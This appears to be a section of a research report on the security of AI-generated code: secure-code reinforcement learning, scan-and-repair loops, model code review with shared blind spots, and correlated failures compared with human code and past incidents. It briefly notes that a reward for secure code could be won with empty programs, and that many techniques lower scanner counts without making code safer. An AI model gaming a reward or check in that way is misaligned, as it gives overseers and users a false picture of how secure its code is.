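A model's developer can train it to prefer secure code, so that users need not ask for it. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, SecCoderX. The model attempts tasks designed to invite a particular flaw, and a second model, trained to detect vulnerabilities, checks each answer for that flaw. Secure answers earn a reward. An empty program would be secure, so the reward also depends on keeping the answer close in length and structure to what the model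 wrote before training.

The researchers scored each model on two sets of security tasks by averaging, over N tasks:

Effective safety rate = (1/N) Σ fᵢsᵢ

Here fᵢ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the code does its job, and sᵢ is 1 if the code is secure and 0 if it is not. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, with two earlier training methods for comparison:

| Training | Secure, % | Function score, % | Effective safety rate, % |
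|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.6 | 57.3 | 32.5 |
| SafeCoder | 43.7 | 40.4 | 20.2 |
| ProSec | 48.3 | 37.2 | 20.5 |
| SecCoderX | 54.0 | 56.3 | 35.8 |

SecCoderX's gain is modest, but the earlier methods made the model less useful overall. Static analysis may have made such methods look successful. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) retested SafeCoder and two other methods in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* and found that static analysis had overstated their security by a factor of 7 to 21. Between 37% and 60% of the outputs that counted as secure did not work.

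Training a model with a vulnerability detector affects everyone who uses the model, so it could remove a shared flaw from much new code. But it discourages only the flaws that the detector recognises. SecCoderX's detector caught 81% of the vulnerable samples in its own tests. If several companies trained their models with the same detector, all of those models could keep producing the flaws it misses.

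General progress has also made models' code more secure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared thirteen current models. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon wrote working, secure code for 73% to 75% of a set of short tasks, compared with 45% to 49% for three smaller open models. On the larger SusVibes tasks, however, the leading models' pass rates were still 38 to 44 percentage points lower on the security tests than on the functional tests.

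### Scanning and automatic repair

Surikov tested a pipeline that finds and repairs flaws just after a model writes the code. It has five steps:

1. A Claude model writes a Python program.
2. CodeQL and Bandit, a scanner for Python, check the program while a separate call to the same model reviews it.
3. Software adds background to the model's findings, including known attack techniques, past vulnerabilities of the same class and advice on safe Python.
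4. The model that wrote the program repairs it.
5. The two scanners check the repaired version.

One version of the pipeline gave the repairing model only the reviewer's findings and the background, while the other also included the scanners' findings. Each version ran ten times on 26 tasks with each of four models.

| Model | Scanner findings per program before repair | After repair, reviewer's findings only | After repair, scanners' findings added |
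|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Overall, findings fell by 42% without the scanners' help and by 57% with it. The 42% figure is the fairer test, because with the scanners' help the model saw some of the findings later used to score it. Between 15% and 22% of repairs introduced at least one new kind of finding, so a second scan is essential. Surikov did not test whether the repaired programs still worked.

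Kadam did test this, using a similar loop that sent scanner findings back to the model. The loop removed 61% to 65% of the scanners' security findings for each of four models. On a standard set of short programming tasks, the share of correct answers fell by 5 to 10 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and two Gemma 4 models, and rose by 4 points for the fourth model. The share did not clearly fall on recent contest problems that the models could not have seen in training, so it is uncertain how much the loop reduces the share of code that works.

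The security benefit is also smaller than scanner results suggest. Kadam compared 29 published security techniques with simply generating several answers and keeping the one that did best on scanners and basic tests. Twenty-three led to fewer scanner detections than this simple method, but only six produced more code that was both working and secure. Many of the changes seem to reduce scanner detections without making the program safer.

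### When everyone uses the same check

A single popular scanner can make a flaw less likely in each application while making its presence more correlated across applications. Suppose 1,000 applications each have an independent 10% chance of containing a certain flaw, and a scanner used on all of them has an 80% chance of catching it. If the scanner either catches the flaw in every application or misses it in every application, each application's chance of keeping the flaw falls to 2%, but there is a 20% chance that about 100 applications all keep it.

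If every team uses a different check, and the checks miss flaws independently, about 20 applications remain flawed, nearly always between 7 and 33. If every team instead uses the same scanner, and there is an 80% chance that its rules cover this flaw, then there is an 80% chance that no application remains flawed and a 20% chance that about 100 do. The average is still 20, but r rises from zero to 0.08 and the standard deviation rises from about 4 to about 40.

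Even in the bad outcome, a shared scanner leaves no more flawed applications than having no scanner, which would leave about 100 every time. A shared scanner therefore does harm only if teams drop other checks because its report is clean. Teams may well be tempted to do so, but a clean report may only mean that the scanner has few useful rules. In the experiment with 400 web applications, a scanner made for PHP produced only four findings in 60 PHP applications.

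### Review by a second model

The same argument applies to models that review code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from the same model family as the model that wrote the code shares its training and therefore its blind spots. Two reviewers that each miss 25% of flaws would together miss about 6% if their misses were independent, but still 25% if they missed the same flaws.

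*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines 265 changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities into nine widely used projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Eight models reviewed each change with access to the rest of the code but no hint about the flaw. Models got credit only for explanations of the cause that Claude Opus 5.5 judged correct.

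The best reviewers found about three quarters of the vulnerabilities: 78% for Grok 4.6, 76% for GPT-6 Sol, 75% for GLM 5.3 and 74% for Claude Opus 5.5. The weakest, MiniMax M3, found 32%. The top scores are a large improvement on the results in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025), where Copilot's reviewer often missed even SQL injection and cross-site scripting, though that study used different code.

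But the models often missed the same vulnerabilities. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 all missed 27 of them. Given their individual error rates, all three would have missed only three or four if their errors had been independent. The other five models found only four of the 27. Some of the remaining 23 may be hard to find, or the judge may have applied its criteria too strictly. Either way, a company that adds a fourth or fifth reviewing model should expect little benefit.

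In 68% of the misses, the reviewing model reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. The four best models still reported problems in 83% to 97% of the changes after the researchers had repaired the vulnerability. Some of those reports may be correct, but a developer has to read them all.

Having a model from another company review generated code may help somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer. The study was also small and tested general errors, not security flaws.

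*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection and proposes using several models to guard against shared blind spots. Results from Yang and colleagues are evidence against relying on that safeguard, as are tests by Ganesh and colleagues, in which mixed pairs of models still had some blind spots.

### Human review

People miss vulnerabilities too. The projects had merged all 265 changes that Yang and colleagues collected, so any human review had failed to stop them. The study left out changes that reviewers had stopped, so it can't be used to estimate how often people miss vulnerabilities.

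Human reviewers can catch bad repairs that a scanner accepts. Kadam cites a user study of an automatic repair tool, CORE, in which reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL. A reviewer who knows the project may also know its unstated policies, which a model cannot get from the code. Reviewers in unrelated projects should also be less likely than copies of one model to make the same mistakes, so human review could lower r as well as p. That advantage shrinks if the reviewers all rely on summaries from the same model.

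### Safe defaults

A library or platform can prevent some flaws whatever the model writes, for example by having safe defaults. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Kimi K3 wrote an insecure import feature using the ordinary loading command of SnakeYAML, a Java library. The feature was insecure because the command's default setting was dangerous. If the default had been safe, the same line of code would not have had this flaw.

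The signed-token tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues provide broader evidence. Most working Go programs had a flaw that working Python programs rarely had. The languages differ in other ways, but the Python library's rule about naming the signature method probably explains most of the gap, and the rule did not stop these Python programs from working.

A safe default lowers p for every project that uses it, whether people or any model wrote the code. The correlation r stays high, because a mistake in the default would affect every project, as the Lovable applications showed, but r matters much less when p is close to zero. Defaults cannot settle questions whose answers differ between projects, such as who may see a particular record.

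### Correcting a shared source

A common source that spreads a flaw can also spread its correction. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, with the same tools and settings. The newer model found 58 vulnerabilities that the older one missed, and missed only four that the older one found. A team that switched models would get most of that improvement without changing anything else. Similarly, a new scanner rule can reveal the same flaw in all 100 applications from the earlier example at once, whereas 100 unrelated mistakes might need 100 separate investigations.

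However, updating a model improves only the code it writes afterwards. Deployed code keeps its flaws until someone patches or replaces it. Let F be the number of deployed applications with a certain flaw, d the share of them that owners fix each month, and N the number of newly deployed applications with the flaw:

F next month = F(1 − d) + N

If 1,000 applications have the flaw and owners fix 5% of the remaining ones each month, about 540 will still have it after a year, even if a model update prevents new cases. An attacker with a working exploit can keep using it on those applications.

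How quickly a central fix reaches deployed code depends on who controls the faulty part. A hosting company can change a setting for every customer, although this may break applications that depend on the old behaviour. When Supabase changed its default in October 2026, it left existing tables as they were. A library's developers can publish a safer version, but each project has to install it.

Models can also search existing code for flaws. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Google's Big Sleep agent started from a recent change to the SQLite database and found a related vulnerability before the affected version came out. Because many programs include SQLite, fixing a flaw there before release protects far more people than fixing one in a single application.

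The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, also makes manufacturers responsible for the security of the software products they sell in the EU, whether people or models wrote the code. Under the timetable as adopted, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 2026, and most other duties begin in December 2027. Those duties include fixing vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years, so they will cover deployed code as well as new code.

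## Comparing shared flaws in human and generated code

People who write the same program independently also make many of the same mistakes. No published study appears to have measured how strongly security flaws correlate in both human and generated code. The closest evidence comes from experiments with conflicting results on ordinary wrong answers, and from cases where one human mistake spread to many projects.

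### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a system runs every version and takes the majority answer. This helps only if the versions rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this condition. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the task, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a trusted version.

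Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If version i fails at rate pᵢ and failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail on the same test is:

P(two or more) = 1 − P(none) − P(exactly one)

P(none) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

P(exactly one) = P(none) × Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)

If the versions failed independently, their observed failure rates would lead to about 127 shared failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The experiment produced 1,255, including two tests on which eight versions failed.

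Students at both universities made some of the same mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer after rounding. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another.

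Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that the critics had described it inaccurately.

Programmers can fail together without copying one another because some inputs are harder than others. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, use a model by Eckhardt and Lee that expresses this idea. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's code fails on a particular input. For two programmers working separately:

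P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence predicts only the first term. The second is positive whenever inputs differ in difficulty. The same reasoning applies to models.

### The same specification with coding agents

Ron and colleagues tested 48 agent-written programs that followed the same 1986 specification, each of which first had to pass 200 tests. These programs had 3.7 times as many shared failures as independence predicts, compared with almost ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio does not necessarily mean that the agent-written programs are more independent, because this measure counts a test once whether two programs fail on it or 18 do.

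The table adds an estimate of r, the average covariance between two programs' failures divided by the average variance. The estimate is calculated from the counts in both studies.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failure rate, p | 0.070% | 0.039% |
| Tests with two or more failures | 1,255 | 429 |
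| Number expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Most programs failing on one test | 8 | 18 |
| Estimated correlation, r | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The agents' programs failed about half as often as the students', but their failures were about eight times as strongly correlated. In each experiment, 21 programs failed at least once. Each of those student programs failed a different number of tests, so no two failed on exactly the same ones. Among the agents' programs, 121 of the 210 pairs failed on exactly the same tests. The totals that Ron and colleagues report imply that 18 of the agents' programs all failed on the same 419 tests. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

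This is the best available evidence that generated programs can be both more reliable on average and more correlated than human ones, but it comes from a single task, and one mistake probably accounts for most of the correlation. Some of the 48 programs were written by the same model in different languages, which could explain some of the overlap but not all of it, since 87 of the 121 identical pairs came from different coding tools. The students' high failure rate may also not be typical of people, as Shape of Code notes that later experiments with human programmers found much lower rates.

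### Three contest problems

Almeida and colleagues compared people and models directly on three programming contest problems, with less clear results. The human programs were old submissions to a contest website, and the generated ones came from 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini. The researchers combined programs in pairs that fail only when both members fail, and calculated:

R = failure rate of a single program / failure rate of a pair

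If failures are independent and each program fails at rate p, the pair fails at rate p², so R = 1/p. More overlap between the programs' failures lowers R.

| Problem | Failure rate of a single program | R under independence | R for people | R for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 |
| Factors and Factorials | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 212 | 119 |
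| Factovisors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 330 | 657 |

On the first problem, flaws in the models' programs overlapped much less than flaws in people's programs, but results for the other two were mixed. The researchers warn that when failure rates are this low, a single remaining mistake can dominate the results. They also used 14 models and, where possible, five temperature settings. Developers who mostly use a few popular tools will probably get less varied code than this, so the test may understate the correlation in practice.

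People and models often failed on different inputs. On Factovisors, pairing a human program with a generated one gave an R of 407 at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which was better than pairing two human programs or two generated ones. Failures may therefore be less correlated in a mixture of human and generated code than in either alone.

Nogueira and colleagues had no human programs for comparison, but they found that 66% of pairs of generated programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. For unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, the share was 72%. Attackers often choose unusual inputs, so this pattern could matter for security, although none of these experiments measured security.

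### Insecure code from Stack Overflow

Developers spread security flaws by copying code long before they had code models. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched 1.3 million Android apps for code that had nearly the same structure and the same fixed values as security-related snippets from Stack Overflow. They labelled 1,360 snippets as secure or insecure by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. They found matches in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. The insecure code in these roughly 197,000 apps could have come from only 1,161 snippets.

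Many of the snippets disabled the certificate check that an app uses to confirm it has reached the right server. Without this check, an attacker who controls the network can impersonate the server and read what the app sends. The same attack can work on any app that relies on such a snippet for its connections. Fischer and colleagues measured vulnerable code and did not measure actual attacks. A match between an app's code and a snippet also does not prove that the developer copied from Stack Overflow, since both could come from an older source.

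Models repeat some human mistakes exactly. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven older models, including GPT-4o, on code that people had often got wrong. About 44% of the models' bugs were identical to past bugs.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) say in *AI Code in the Wild* that nearly identical insecure templates recur in unrelated projects because developers use the same models. This would be direct evidence of correlated insecurity, but the study does not report how many templates or projects were involved. Its method for recognising AI-generated code is also unreliable. The published accuracy figures imply that it labels about 29% of human-written files as AI-generated. It gave that label to 25% to 45% of files in popular repositories, depending on the language, so many of those files could have been written by humans.

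### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A flaw in a shared component can reach far more projects than a flaw in copied code. The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites, according to a report quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP set off emergency patching worldwide (Kerner, 2026, *PHP2Shell explained*). An attacker could use them to run code on a server without logging in. Unconfirmed reports traced the flaws back to PHP 5, released in 2004, long before code models.

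The PHP team released fixes on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that security companies had already seen attempts to exploit the flaws, and Amazon dated one attempt to 17 October. Some very large websites said hackers had targeted them, *PHP releases emergency fixes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports. By 26 October, SC Media UK had reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

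In the variance formula, r is close to 1 for websites that run the same vulnerable version of PHP, because either all of them have the flaw or none do. No study has found a correlation that strong in generated code. Generated PHP applications have the flaw too, since they run on the same component.

One set of fixes could protect all these websites once their owners or hosting companies installed it, but the emergency releases covered only PHP 8.2 to 8.5. Maintainers may also leave some flaws for later. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a further flaw that did not get an emergency fix.

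### Six cases compared

The table compares these two human cases with four from generated code.

| Case | Source of the shared error | Projects reached | Ease of prediction | Evidence of real harm | Central repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws | One human-written component | Up to 70% of websites | Easy once public | Attempted attacks, but no mass exploitation reported by 26 October | One fix, which each site must install |
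| Stack Overflow snippets | Human answers | About 197,000 Android apps | Easy, by searching for the same code | Not measured | Poor, as correcting an answer leaves existing apps unchanged |
| Lovable databases | A platform's default and generated code | 170 projects in 2025 and 7,403 in a later, different scan | Easy, as one script can check many sites | Exposed private data, including passport numbers | Partial, as a new default leaves old tables open |
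| Repeated secret keys | Models' habits | One value in 1,182 test applications | Easy, with a short list of common keys | None found, as these were test applications | Poor, as each owner must replace the key |
| Flaws predicted by FSTab | Habits of one or several models | Test applications only | Moderate, with a correct prediction for about 70% of those tested | None found | Poor for existing code, though a better model helps new code |
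| Invented packages | Models trained on similar text | 237 repositories for `react-codeshift`, many of them forks | Easy, as five models produced 104 of the same names | Malware under an invented name, but no confirmed victim | Good, as a registry can block a name |

The two largest cases involve human-written code, although the figures for reach count different things and so rank the cases only roughly. The figures do not support the idea that generated code has introduced shared flaws on a larger scale than human code has. The clearest harm in the generated cases, at Lovable, also involved a platform's default.

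Insecure functions that developers took from a website or a model are hard to fix centrally because nobody controls all the copies. The generated ones may also be harder to find, because a model can write the same flaw in many different ways.

### A lower average with worse extremes

The earlier example of a model that halves the flaw rate assumed that human programmers' flaws are independent. Suppose instead that flaws are correlated in both kinds of code. Among 1,000 applications, human code has a 10% flaw rate and a correlation of 0.01, while generated code has a 5% flaw rate and a correlation of 0.20. The variance formula gives:

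Human variance = 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.90 × (1 + 999 × 0.01) ≈ 989

Generated variance = 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1 + 999 × 0.20) ≈ 9,538

The standard deviations are the square roots of the variances, about 31 and 98. The last two rows of the table use the earlier common-source model, in which each application takes the code from one source with probability √r.

| | Human code | Generated code |
|---|---|---|
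| Mean number of flawed applications | 100 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 31 | 98 |
| If the common source is sound | About 90 (90% chance) | About 28 (95% chance) |
| If the common source is flawed | About 190 (10% chance) | About 475 (5% chance) |

Generated code does better 95% of the time. But an attacker who needs at least 300 targets would find them 5% of the time in generated code and almost never in human code.

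Whether human or generated code is preferable depends on how damage grows with the number of flawed applications. If each flawed application causes the same damage, generated code halves the expected total. If many simultaneous attacks overwhelm responders, damage may grow faster than the number of flawed applications. For example, if it grows with the square of that number, the expected damage is proportional to the square of the mean plus the variance. This is about 10,989 for human code and 12,038 for generated code, so generated code is slightly worse in that case.

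All four inputs are assumptions. The two correlations happen to be close to the estimates from the missile interceptor experiments, but those estimates concern wrong answers to one task, not security flaws in different applications. The result also depends on human code being much less correlated than generated code. If human code also had a correlation of 0.20, its standard deviation would be about 134, and generated code would have both the lower average and the smaller spread.
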